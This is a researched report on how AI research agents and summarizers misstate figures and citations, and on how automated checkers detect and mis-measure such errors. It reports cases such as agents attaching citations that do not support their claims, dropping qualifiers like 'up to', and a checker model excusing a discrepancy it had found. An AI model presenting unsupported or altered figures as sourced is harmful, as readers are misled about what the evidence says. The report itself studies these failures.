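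Repeating a question daily can reveal whether an assistant's answers change, which the broadcasters' design could not. Each of their journalists rated one answer per question from each assistant, so an assistant that gave a correct figure might have given a wrong one a day later. Full Fact scored consistency separately and found clear failures in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

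## Figures and citations in long research reports written by AI agents

Deep research agents answer broad questions by searching the web in many steps and writing long reports with citations. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. Perplexity's reports averaged 25 pairs of a claim and a cited source, while OpenAI's averaged 109, and few readers will open that many links to check the figures.

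### From web page to report

Fan and colleagues divide the agent's work into three stages: clarifying the request, investigating, and writing. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes the last two stages of its own agent in enough detail to show where a figure can change. Suppose the agent finds the invented trial from earlier, in which 30% of older adults on a drug and 20% on a placebo reported side effects.

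- **Search snippets.** The software turns a question into several searches and gets back a line or two from each page. A snippet might include the 30% but not the placebo group. In a more thorough mode, Nomad opens each page and has a model summarize it, with an instruction to quote directly.
- **Notes.** Another model call combines the page summaries into one answer. The agent that directs the research sees this answer, not the pages, so if a summary omits the patients' age, the agent may never learn it.
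- **Merging.** If a second trial found side effects in 24% of patients, the report may give a range of 24% to 30%, even if one trial counted after four weeks and the other after twelve.
- **Citation.** After drafting, Nomad compares each sentence with its stored source records and adds or removes citations. It may also make small changes to the wording. The source it attaches need not be the one that supplied the figure.

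Jia and colleagues' main example is a report on hiring more health and care workers. In the agent's notes, investment in care could create "up to 299 million jobs", but the report's outline refers to "the 299 million care-jobs estimate", without the "up to". The outline also included a planned figure for the effect on workers' share of national income, although the agent had noted that this effect was still unquantified. The paper prints only condensed versions of the notes and outline, so the finished report may have been more careful. At the writing stage, the model did leave out a planned chart because the notes lacked the values for it.

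### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports and checked each claim against each source it cited. They first checked whether the link opened. A judging model then read the first 5,000 characters of the page to decide whether it was on the same topic as the claim. The model also judged whether the page supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. A claim failed this last check if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain.

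| Model | Queries with a cited report | Links that work | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
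| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

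A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half of its claims passed the last check. That check covers all kinds of facts, so the paper gives no separate rate for numbers.

The paper calls the range from 24% to 77% "a 53% spread", but the difference is 53 percentage points (52.4 before rounding), and the highest rate is more than three times the lowest. The abstract also says that "fewer than half" of the open-source models produced cited reports. All three did, but for only 17% to 40% of their queries, so the abstract misreports a share of queries as a share of models.

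The number of queries is uncertain too. The paper gives 130, but no whole number of successes out of 130 produces rates such as 83.3% or 16.7%, while a total of 30 fits all of them. If each model had 30 queries, Pixtral Large's results come from only five reports.

The researchers calibrated the judging model by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with it. Two of the scoring rules may make support look worse than a reader would judge it. A citation at the end of a passage counts as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, including any that are the agent's own analysis. And if a sentence cites two pages that each support half of it, it can fail the check against each page.

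Fan and colleagues also scored pairs, but separated full support from partial support. Their judge, GPT-4o, rated 71% of pairs from OpenAI as fully supported, compared with 69% from Qwen, 56% from Perplexity and 55% from Gemini. At those rates, an average OpenAI report had about 32 pairs without full support and an average Perplexity report about 11, because the OpenAI report had many more citations.

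The team compared this judge with three experts on 120 Qwen reports. The judge's support score for a report differed from the experts' by an average of 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on those same reports, so the gap on new reports could be larger.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make.

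| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported claims | Claude Opus 4.6: supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Averaged across the two models, support fell from 79.3% to 37.3%. The paper summarizes this as a drop of about 42%, but the 42 is again in percentage points, the average of 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. The relative drop was 53%.

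Claude's fairly steady decline is convincing, but the size of the drop is less certain. The paper does not give the number of claims at each depth, and the starting rates of 78.6% and 80.0% could come from samples as small as 14 and 5 claims. GPT-5.4 reached 47.7% in the main comparison, better than its result at any limit above two calls, so its steep decline may depend partly on which questions the researchers used.

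Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. The scoring could also contribute, because an agent that finds more pages may cite several for one sentence, and each page then has to support the whole sentence on its own.

### Searching for the digits

Jia and colleagues score numbers separately, using fixed rules instead of a judging model. Their software extracts the numbers from each sentence, list item or table row and converts them to a standard form, so that $1.5M becomes 1500000. It then looks for each number in the nearest citation and widens the search until it finds a match.

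| Where the software finds the number | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence, item or row | Reference | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section; the sentence has no citation | Section reference | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section; the sentence cites something else | Misattributed, section | 0.4 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report; the sentence has no citation | Report reference | 0.7 |
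| In a source cited elsewhere in the report; the sentence cites something else | Misattributed, report | 0.2 |
| In the text of an earlier section | Previous section | 0.5 |
| In the agent's research history | Explorer | 0.5 |
| Nowhere, and the cited pages are readable | Incorrect reference | 0 |
| Nowhere, and the claim has no citation | No reference | 0 |
| Nowhere, and the cited pages are unreadable | Unverified | 0.1 |

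The labels distinguish misattributed numbers from unsupported ones. The 30% is misattributed if the sentence cites one page for it but only another page in the section contains it, in which case moving the citation may fix the problem. It is unsupported if none of the readable sources contains it.

However, a matching number in the source may describe something different. In Jia and colleagues' example, a report states that revenue grew 15%, but the cited source says that the number of users grew 15%. The numeric check gives this claim a full score. A wider search makes such coincidental matches more likely, so a number labeled as misattributed may have no real source.

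Repeating an invented figure also raises its average score. The figure scores 0 when it first appears and 0.5 when a later section repeats it, so the two mentions average 0.25. A correct sum or difference can fail, as it can in a simple search of annual reports, because the result appears in none of the sources.

To catch mismatched meanings, Jia and colleagues added a second check, in which a model judges whether any of the cited sources supports the whole claim. They compared Nomad with OpenAI's o3-deep-research and the open-source GPT Researcher. Each system wrote 35 reports in each of four settings (two subjects, each with and without a supplied collection of documents). The table gives the range across the settings.

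| System | Numeric score (0–100) | Numbers classed as grounded | Claim-support score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomad | 60.2–67.5 | 76–84% | 45.5–68.2 |
| o3-deep-research | 64.7–78.0 | 22–33% | 72.9–82.4 |
| GPT Researcher | 33.5–45.3 | 11–21% | 27.6–47.8 |

Nomad has a much higher share of grounded numbers than o3-deep-research, but a slightly lower numeric score in three of the four settings. The paper attributes this difference to the weights, but they cannot fully explain it. If 33% of a system's numbers were grounded and scored 1.0, and all the rest scored 0.5, the total would be 66.5, yet o3-deep-research reached 78.0 in one setting. A few reports full of ungrounded numbers could produce this pattern if the numeric score gives every report equal weight. Until the discrepancy is explained, neither measure is a sound basis for ranking the two systems.

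o3-deep-research has the higher claim-support scores throughout. With the supplied collection of papers on AI agents, Nomad scored 65.9 for numbers but 45.5 for claim support. This fits the revenue example, where the source has the right digits but does not support the sentence. However, the gap does not measure how often numbers are mismatched, because the claim-support check also covers claims without numbers and uses different weights.

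### One set of answers, several error rates

The strictness of the model that checks citations can change the measured error rate severalfold. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same cited answers to scientific questions. Four open-weight models wrote the answers, using two published research pipelines and a plain baseline. The most lenient checker flagged about 3% of the baseline's citations as unsupported, while the strictest flagged roughly 14% to 18%.

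Goo and colleagues attribute most of this increase to false alarms. On 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages, the lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones. The strict checker accepted only 25% of the supported claims but rejected 97% of the unsupported ones. These error rates do not carry over to the agents' answers, because if the strict checker had wrongly rejected three-quarters of the supported claims there, it would have flagged far more than 18% of citations.

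The checkers also flagged different citations. When three of them judged 300 cited sentences, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. Onweller and colleagues' 24% to 77% therefore depends on their judge and scoring rules, and subtracting it from 100% does not make it comparable with Goo and colleagues' 3% to 18%.

Differences may also come from how much of a source the checker reads. Goo and colleagues searched the full cited passage and warn that reading only its opening can multiply the apparent rate of unsupported citations. Onweller and colleagues mention a 5,000-character limit for their relevance check but do not say whether it also applied to the support check.

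### What the statistical bound guarantees

Since no checker was reliable by itself, Goo and colleagues added a bound on how many unsupported citations a checker would miss. The method, conformal prediction, starts with citations that people have labeled as unsupported. The checker scores how likely each cited passage is to support its claim, and the researchers use these scores to set a threshold. Any citation that scores at or below the threshold goes to a person for review.

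With *n* labeled citations and a target catch rate of 1 − *α*, the threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉th lowest score. For 99 citations and a 90% target, that is the 90th lowest. If a new unsupported citation is like the labeled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This holds even if the checker is poor, though a poor checker sends more good citations for review.

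The guarantee applies to the average catch rate, so the rate in a single batch can be lower. It does not limit false alarms or show that a report's conclusions are correct. Most importantly, it depends on new errors resembling the labeled ones. Goo and colleagues calibrated the threshold on mismatched passages from the same papers, which were fairly easy to recognize. A threshold set to catch 90% of these mismatches caught only 37% of harder cases, in which the passage was on topic but did not support the claim.

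If a report gives 35% and cites a page that gives 30%, the error would probably be one of the harder ones to detect, because nearly every other word matches. Recalibrating the system on similar errors restores the guarantee, but more citations then need review. At the original 90% setting, the system flagged about 3% of citations from one research pipeline and 6% from the other.

Goo and colleagues also tried to repair flagged citations by searching the other retrieved passages for a better source. For most of the genuinely unsupported claims, no retrieved passage supported them, so moving the citation would not have helped.

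### Checking scale, date and denominator

Of these judging procedures, the one in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full check of a quantitative claim. The paper compares 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks. When a score depends on an uncertain fact, the judging model can request a check and must quote the exact passage in the report. A second model reads the cited source, with instructions to "preserve all conditions, scale, dates, denominator and qualifications". It gives one verdict on whether the citation supports the claim and another on whether the claim is true, for which it can use additional sources. If a source supports only part of a claim, the verdict is partial support.

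One Gemini report described removing alcohol from wine with a spinning cone column, in two stages at 26–32°C and 35–45°C. The study it cited covered a different technology, GoLo, which runs continuously under other conditions. The check lowered the evidence score from 4 to 3 out of 5. The temperatures could still be right for a spinning cone column, so it is useful to judge separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true.

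In another case, the task allowed only research from before May 2024, but the report cited a study of 413 caregivers dated just "2024". Checking showed that the study had appeared in September, so the report's score for following the time limit fell from 4 to 3.

Overall scores for evidence ranged from 86.1 out of 100 for ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 to 39.6 for Qwen. These scores combine the quality of sources with how well they support the claims, so they are not shares of correct claims. Qwen came a close second for full support in Fan and colleagues' test a year earlier. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, but Fan's team also included employees of Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and the later team included employees of Meituan, whose LongCat came second for evidence in that study.

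Wu and colleagues compared their method's preferences with one person's on 80 pairs of reports. The method matched the person's overall preference in 69 pairs (86.25%), with or without the source checks. On evidence it matched in only 47 (58.75%), the lowest agreement among the five criteria. This is a weak test of whether the checks found real errors, because the reviewer received the reports and definitions of the criteria but not the source checks, and may not have opened the cited pages.

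The researchers did not separately test the instruction about scale, dates and denominators, so its effect is unknown. In their audit, they found that the checks sometimes confused publication years. Some scores also fell because a source could not be opened, although under the instructions this should not count against a claim.

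## Whether automated checks notice a changed number

Most error rates for AI-written reports come from an automated checker, which can itself miss a changed number or flag a correct one. Some checkers match numbers by fixed rules, as Nomad's number search does. They take little compute and give the same result every time, but they largely ignore what a number describes. Other checkers are language models that read the claim and the source and give a verdict. These use the surrounding words, but they sometimes detect a discrepancy and classify it as acceptable.

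### Matching numbers by rule

The Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI) scores the numbers in a summary. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) introduced it in *CHI*, alongside similar scores for names and for relationships between them.

The software extracts quantities from the source, the summary and a reference summary, usually written by a person. It finds them with text patterns and a program that recognizes amounts, percentages and dates. It also stores each number with a nearby noun phrase, such as "acquisition price" or "annual revenue". Two numbers match if they pass any one of four tests.

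| Mode | What it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same value in another format | 2,500 and 2.5K |
| Tolerance | Values within 5% of each other | 2,487,000 and "approximately 2.5 million" |
| Derived | The result of arithmetic on the source's numbers | Quarters of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion, and a half-year of $2.5 billion |
| Temporal | The same date in another form | "last Tuesday" and the calendar date |

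These modes are a sensible response to the many legitimate numbers that a plain search for digits flags, but each mode also lets errors through. In the invented trial, 30% of people on the drug reported side effects. A summary that gives 31% passes, because 31 is only 3.3% more than 30, and so does any figure from 28.5% to 31.5%. The published description does not exempt years from the tolerance, so a summary that changes 2024 to 2023 may also pass, because the two numbers differ by less than 0.05%.

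The derived mode has a similar weakness. If the software accepts the sum of any two source numbers, it would accept "50% of participants reported side effects", although the true figure is 25%, because the trial's two rates, 30% and 20%, add up to 50%.

The check can also pass a number used in the wrong context, because it uses the stored noun phrases only to choose between several matching numbers. If the source mentions $75 million once, as profit, a summary that reports $75 million of debt still counts as a match.

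### What the formula rewards

Let n(S), n(R) and n(G) be how many numbers the source, the reference and the generated summary contain. Let n(SG) be how many numbers the source and the summary share, and so on for the other overlaps. QHI combines five factors.

| Factor | Formula | Intended to count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 n(SRG) ÷ (n(S) + n(R) + n(G)) | Numbers in all three texts |
| B | 2 n(RG) ÷ (n(R) + n(G)) | Numbers in the reference and the summary |
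| C | 2 n(SG) ÷ (n(S) + n(G)) | Source numbers that the reference left out |
| D | (n(G) − n(RG) − n(SG) + n(SRG)) ÷ n(G) | Numbers in neither the source nor the reference |
| E | (n(R) − n(SR) + n(SRG)) ÷ (n(R) + n(G)) | Reference numbers that the summary omits |

A and B raise the score, and the others lower it:

QHI = (e^A + e^B) ÷ (e^A + e^B + e^C + e^D + e^E)

Here e is about 2.718. If the three texts contain exactly the same numbers, A, B and C are 1, D is 0 and E is 0.5, so the score is 2e ÷ (3e + 1 + e^0.5), or about 0.50. If all the summary's numbers are invented and the reference's numbers come from the source, D is 1 and the other factors are 0, so the score is 2 ÷ (4 + e), or about 0.30.

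| Numbers in the summary | QHI |
|---|---|
| The same as in the source and the reference | 0.50 |
| The same as in the reference, but none in the source | 0.50 |
| Two, one of them wrong; the source and reference share the same two | 0.42 |
| Two of the source's four; the reference uses the other two | 0.34 |
| All invented | 0.30 |

A summary can therefore get full marks for numbers that the source does not contain, as long as the reference contains them. Katwe and colleagues call this "positive hallucination" and regard it as useful abstraction. That makes sense if the reference gives a correct total, but the formula also rewards repeating a mistake in the reference. A summary that correctly reports numbers from the source, but not the ones in the reference, scores only slightly better than one that invents all its numbers.

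As printed, two of the factors work against their purpose. Factor C counts every number the summary shares with the source, so copying numbers correctly lowers the score. Factor E penalizes a summary for including the reference's numbers when all of them come from the source. It is 0 if the summary omits them all and rises as the summary includes more of them.

The index is also of limited use when a model summarizes a document for the first time, because no reference summary exists. Without one, a summary that repeats the source's numbers exactly and one that invents all of its numbers both score 0.30.

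Katwe and colleagues say the score runs from 0 to 1, and one of their case studies lists 0.95 for a summary with a correct percentage. The printed formula cannot produce 0.95, because even if A and B were 1 and the other three factors were 0, the score would be 2e ÷ (2e + 3), or 0.64. Either the software uses a different formula or the case study is wrong.

### How well the index agrees with people

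Katwe and colleagues compared QHI with human ratings in SummEval, an existing collection of 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems. They averaged each system's scores and checked whether the index and the human raters ranked the systems similarly. The correlation was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

The human score in that comparison averaged four ratings, for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. Only consistency concerns faithfulness, and the correlation with that rating alone was 0.07. Even the 0.39 correlation could be due to chance, because Katwe and colleagues report that another checker's 0.41 on the same 16 systems was not statistically significant.

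Katwe and colleagues present the 0.39 as agreement with human judgments of quantities, but the same figure appears in their table of general SummEval ratings, and they say they collected no new human data. SummEval's raters also gave 81.6% of the summaries the top mark for consistency, which leaves few errors for any checker to find.

A better test would change numbers in good summaries and check whether the QHI score falls. The researchers created summaries with swapped numbers, but their main results do not give QHI scores for them, so it is still unknown how often QHI detects a changed number.

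### Models that classify citation errors

Liu and colleagues tested eight models as checkers on VeriCite, their dataset of 1,453 citations of scientific papers. Each citation comes with the passage that should support it, so the model does not have to search. The model must label the citation as correct or as having one of nine kinds of error.

The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The ranges cover all eight models with reasoning switched on, meaning they write out intermediate steps before answering.

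| Label | What goes wrong | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
| No evidence | The source has nothing to support the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Entity error | A name, place or other detail changes | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Opposite | A positive finding becomes negative, or the reverse | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Numeric error | A value changes | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Over-generalization | The claim is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
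| Over-specific | The claim is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Tortured phrase | A standard term becomes nonsense | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | None of the above | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

The models were much better at identifying changed values, such as 30% becoming 50%, than changes of scope, such as extending a finding about Twitter to all social media. Context mismatches, where a real number has the wrong label, have no separate category. They would probably count as entity errors, on which the models scored no higher than 0.55.

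*LongNovel* (2026), which tested models on summaries of novels, found a similar contrast. The chat version of GPT-5.2 identified 82.8% of numerical errors, the best result of any model, but only 36.3% of errors in the order of events.

A model can score low in VeriCite even when it detects a bad citation, for example if it labels an over-generalization as partial evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore merged the nine error types and scored only whether models distinguished correct citations from incorrect ones. With reasoning, the models averaged 94.5% on this measure.

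That figure conflicts with the table above. The simpler measure is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct citations and one for incorrect ones. F1 cannot exceed 1, so a model that scores 0.82 on correct citations can average at most 0.91, but the paper reports 0.95 for one model with that score. The reported scores for all eight models have this problem, so it is unclear how often the models accepted a bad citation.

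Researchers also created most of the errors by distorting correct citations by hand, so the errors may be cleaner than real ones. One real case in the paper has both a wrong number and a wrong description of what it measures, so the label "numeric error" covers only part of the problem. An article cited a source for 32% "loss to follow-up" among patients awaiting HIV treatment, but the source passage gives 23%, and that figure includes early deaths as well as patients lost to follow-up.

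### Reasoning, and the difference between 278 and 300

Seven of the models could work with or without reasoning. On average, reasoning raised their score for over-generalization from 0.18 to 0.39 and for partial evidence from 0.13 to 0.32. Their score for numeric errors rose from 0.68 to 0.81, although Liu and colleagues write that reasoning added little there. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 0.54 to 0.80. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose average across all ten labels fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.47.

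Reasoning helps a model find a discrepancy, but the model also has to decide whether the discrepancy matters. In one VeriCite case, the source reports 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an older one, and the citation gives the difference as 300. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly calculated the difference as 278, but called 300 "a reasonable approximation" and labeled the citation correct.

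The annotators counted the change from 278 to 300 as an error, but 278 does round to 300 to the nearest hundred. The prompt defined a numeric error as altering a key value and set no tolerance, so the model applied its own. Under QHI's 5% rule, 300 would be rejected because it is 7.9% too high, but 31% would be accepted in place of 30%. A checker needs a stated tolerance that suits the kind of number.

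### Editing the numbers in true claims

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested more directly whether models notice a changed number. They took real claims that fact-checkers had rated true, along with the evidence, and altered the numbers to make the claims false. They tested 11 set-ups of models available in 2025, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. The table illustrates the edits using the invented trial's 30%, and its last column gives the share of false claims that the models rejected when the prompt contained no examples.

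| Edit | 30% becomes | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random number with as many digits | 74% | 79–97% |
| Range that excludes the true value | between 35% and 40% | 75–93% |
| "About" with a value roughly 40% to 50% off | about 40% | 68–95% |
| Value raised by 10% and written in words | thirty-three percent | 56–86% |
| Minus sign | −30% | 25–63% |
| Number hidden behind # signs | ### | 11–26% |

The abstract reports accuracy drops of "up to 62%" for leading proprietary systems. This figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 85.0% of unaltered true claims but rejected only 22.9% of claims with hidden numbers when the prompt included two examples. That is a drop of 62 percentage points, or 73% in relative terms. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had larger drops on the same test, of 73 and 83 points.

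These large drops come from hidden numbers and minus signs, which are rare in summaries. Models often filled in the hidden number from the evidence and dismissed the minus sign as a typing error. They did much better when one number replaced another, which is the usual form of a value error. Numbers written in words are still a concern, because the models missed between 14% and 44% of those that were 10% too high.

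Those rejection rates also overstate the accuracy of a model that rejects claims too readily. GPT-5 rejected 89% of random replacements, but also 24% of unaltered true claims. Legitimate restatements caused more false alarms. When the researchers replaced a number with a range that contained it, the models accepted 44% to 80% of the claims, depending on the set-up.

Aarnes and Setty then added an example of each edit to the prompt. One model had treated a claim of $330,000 as a minor departure from the $300,000 in the evidence, much as Claude did with 278 and 300, but rejected the claim after seeing the examples. Qwen3-32B without reasoning rejected 68% of claims with hidden numbers, up from 16%. However, it accepted only 44% of harmless ranges, down from 62%, so the examples also made it stricter about correct claims.

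### Training a model on altered claims

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) repeated the test a year later with newer models. GPT-5.4 Pro, which is still a generation older than the GPT-6.1 Sol in VeriCite, rejected 74.0% of the claims that the edits made false. That average again includes the rates for hidden numbers (17%) and minus signs (39%). On the four edits that substitute a real value, it rejected 86% to 93%, or about 90% overall.

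The researchers also trained versions of the small open model Qwen3-8B to do the task, using unaltered claims, altered claims or both. They left out one kind of edit at a time to see which mattered. The table shows how often each version rejected claims that an edit had made false, and how often it accepted true claims with a harmless "about" before a rounded number.

| Training | False claims rejected | True "about" claims accepted |
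|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 80.5% |
| Unaltered claims only | 8.7% | 96.4% |
| Unaltered claims and all six edits | 97.7% | 89.2% |
| Same, without hidden numbers | 79.1% | 93.5% |
| Same, without numbers in words | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| Same, without "about" | 98.5% | 54.0% |
| Same, without random numbers | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| All six edits, without unaltered claims | 98.7% | 92.8% |

Training the model only on ordinary claims made it almost useless for detecting changed numbers. It still classified unaltered claims well, but it kept accepting true claims after their numbers had been changed. Aarnes and Setty conclude that it had learned to confirm a claim's wording without comparing the claim with the evidence.

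Training examples with hidden numbers and with numbers written in words were essential for robustness, because no other edit taught the model to handle them. The "about" examples weren't needed for catching errors, and the researchers call them redundant, but without them the model rejected nearly half of the true claims that contained a harmless "about".

The untrained model did worst on small changes, judging 88% of claims correctly when the new value was within 10% of the original, compared with 97% when the change exceeded 100%. Training helped most with changes of up to 25%, where accuracy rose by about 8 points. These figures overstate how often a model catches a new error, because they include claims that were already false before the edit, which models usually judge correctly.

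In Spanish, the trained model rejected 97.1% of the claims that had become false, and the untrained model rejected 73.7%. But the untrained model gave a readable verdict on only 175 of 717 claims, and its rate drops to 18.0% if the rest count as failures.

### When the evidence changes instead of the claim

Training on altered claims also had a serious side effect. Aarnes and Setty tested the trained model on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs a claim with the versions of a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit. They selected 5,227 pairs in which a changed number makes one version support the claim and the other contradict it.

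The untrained model judged both versions correctly in 84.3% of the pairs, but the trained model did so in 54.5%. The share of pairs in which the model accepted a claim that the evidence contradicted rose from 8.4% before training to 31.5% after. In a typical mistake, the trained model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for "more than $25 million". It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are close, which worked on the edited claims but fails when a claim sets a limit.

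A prompt that explained this mistake recovered only about half the loss. The trained model had also stopped writing its reasoning, even when the prompt asked for it. Training on both datasets together solved the problem, with 98.2% accuracy on the altered claims and 98.3% on VitaminC. A checker can therefore do very well on one kind of numerical error while getting worse at another, and a single accuracy score will not show this.

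### Correcting a published error rate

A checker's mistakes affect every error rate it produces. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of wrong claims that the checker accepts, and the false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct claims that it flags. These terms are not standard. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which compares eight models as checkers, uses "false positive" for a bad citation that the checker accepts, which this report calls a miss.

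If the true error rate is *t*, the checker flags a share *p* of all claims:

*p* = (1 − *m*)*t* + *f*(1 − *t*)

The untrained Qwen3-8B has realistic error rates for a checker. On VitaminC, it wrongly accepted 8.4% of the contradicting versions and wrongly rejected 8.8% of the supporting ones, counting unreadable answers as errors. Suppose a checker with those rates examines 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. It catches about 46 of the 50 but also flags about 84 of the 950 correct claims, so the measured error rate is 13% when the true rate is 5%.

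| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 90% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 65% |
| 20% | 25.4% | 28% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 9% |

The distortion is greatest when errors are rare, because nearly all claims are then correct and can be wrongly flagged. It also understates differences between systems. A system with a 5% error rate makes five times as many errors as one with a 1% rate, but its measured rate is only a third higher.

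When errors are very rare, even an excellent checker can raise too many false alarms to be reliable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 is a violation, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. Spörer found a similarly low rate of unsupported claims for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.08%. A checker with a 0.08% false alarm rate would produce that figure even if the model had made no errors.

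When both of the checker's rates are known, one can work backwards from the measured rate:

*t* = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

For a measured rate of 12.9%, this gives (0.129 − 0.088) ÷ 0.828, or about 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes its use with language models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying it and reporting a confidence interval. In its example, the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so a system that is always wrong has a measured accuracy of 30%, and a perfect one has 90%.

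### When the correction fails

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the checker is so poor that 1 − *m* − *f* is small. The strict checker in Goo and colleagues' study of scientific citations missed 3% of unsupported claims (*m*) and flagged 75% of supported ones (*f*), which leaves 0.22. Dividing by 0.22 makes any error in the measured rate about four and a half times as large.

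The error rates measured for their lenient checker on human-labeled pairs cannot apply to the agents' answers. On the labeled pairs, the checker missed 46% of unsupported claims and flagged 10% of supported ones. On the answers, it flagged only about 3% of citations. With these figures, the formula puts the share of unsupported citations at (0.03 − 0.10) ÷ 0.44, or −16%, which is impossible.

Estimating a checker's error rates from a small set of labeled cases also leaves a lot of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It used error rates from 164 labeled pairs of comments to correct the model's results for 65,704 pairs. The model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false alarm rate was therefore 3 in 94, or 3.2%, with a 95% confidence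 interval of about 0.7% to 9%. If a checker with those results flagged 13% of claims, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, even if the miss rate were known exactly.

A checker's reported defect rate can be corrected for the defects it misses, unless it flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that monitored conversations with AI agents handling transactions and caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a checker raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% would imply a true rate of about 50%. If it reported 0%, as the model did on one set of conversations, the true rate could be almost anything, and only human review could narrow it down.

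### False alarms that turn out to be real errors

The false alarm rate is calculated from human labels, which can also be wrong. A benchmark usually counts a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that people often accept a summary when most of its sentences are right. They reviewed 78 sentences that five models had all flagged in summaries people had labeled faithful, and 61 of them (78%) were unfaithful.

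A summary can be accurate except for one wrong figure. If a checker flags that figure but the human label for the summary is "faithful", the benchmark records a false alarm. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found the same problem in a test that planted false claims. The test recorded a false alarm whenever a checker flagged an answer that had avoided the planted claim. A human review of 25 such cases found no real false alarms, and in 22 of them the checker had caught a different error.

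An inflated false alarm rate makes the corrected error rate too low. If half of the false alarms in the worked example were real errors that the human labels had missed, the false alarm rate would be 4.4% instead of 8.8%. A measured rate of 12.9% would then mean that nearly 10% of claims were wrong, about twice the original estimate.

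## What supplying the source text fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval grounding is meant to prevent wrong numbers by giving the model the source to copy from, whereas a checker can find them only after the model has written them. News assistants and deep research agents already use retrieval grounding, and they still misreport figures.

Suppose someone asks a grounded model what share of people on the drug in the invented trial reported side effects. The source gives 30%, but the answer can still go wrong in three ways:

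- The search misses the right passage. It returns a report on another trial of the same drug, and the model gives that trial's 24%.
- The search finds the passage, but the model misreads it and gives 20%, the rate for the placebo group.
- The model has the passage but prefers what it remembers. It writes 15%, because that was the usual figure in the text it learned from.

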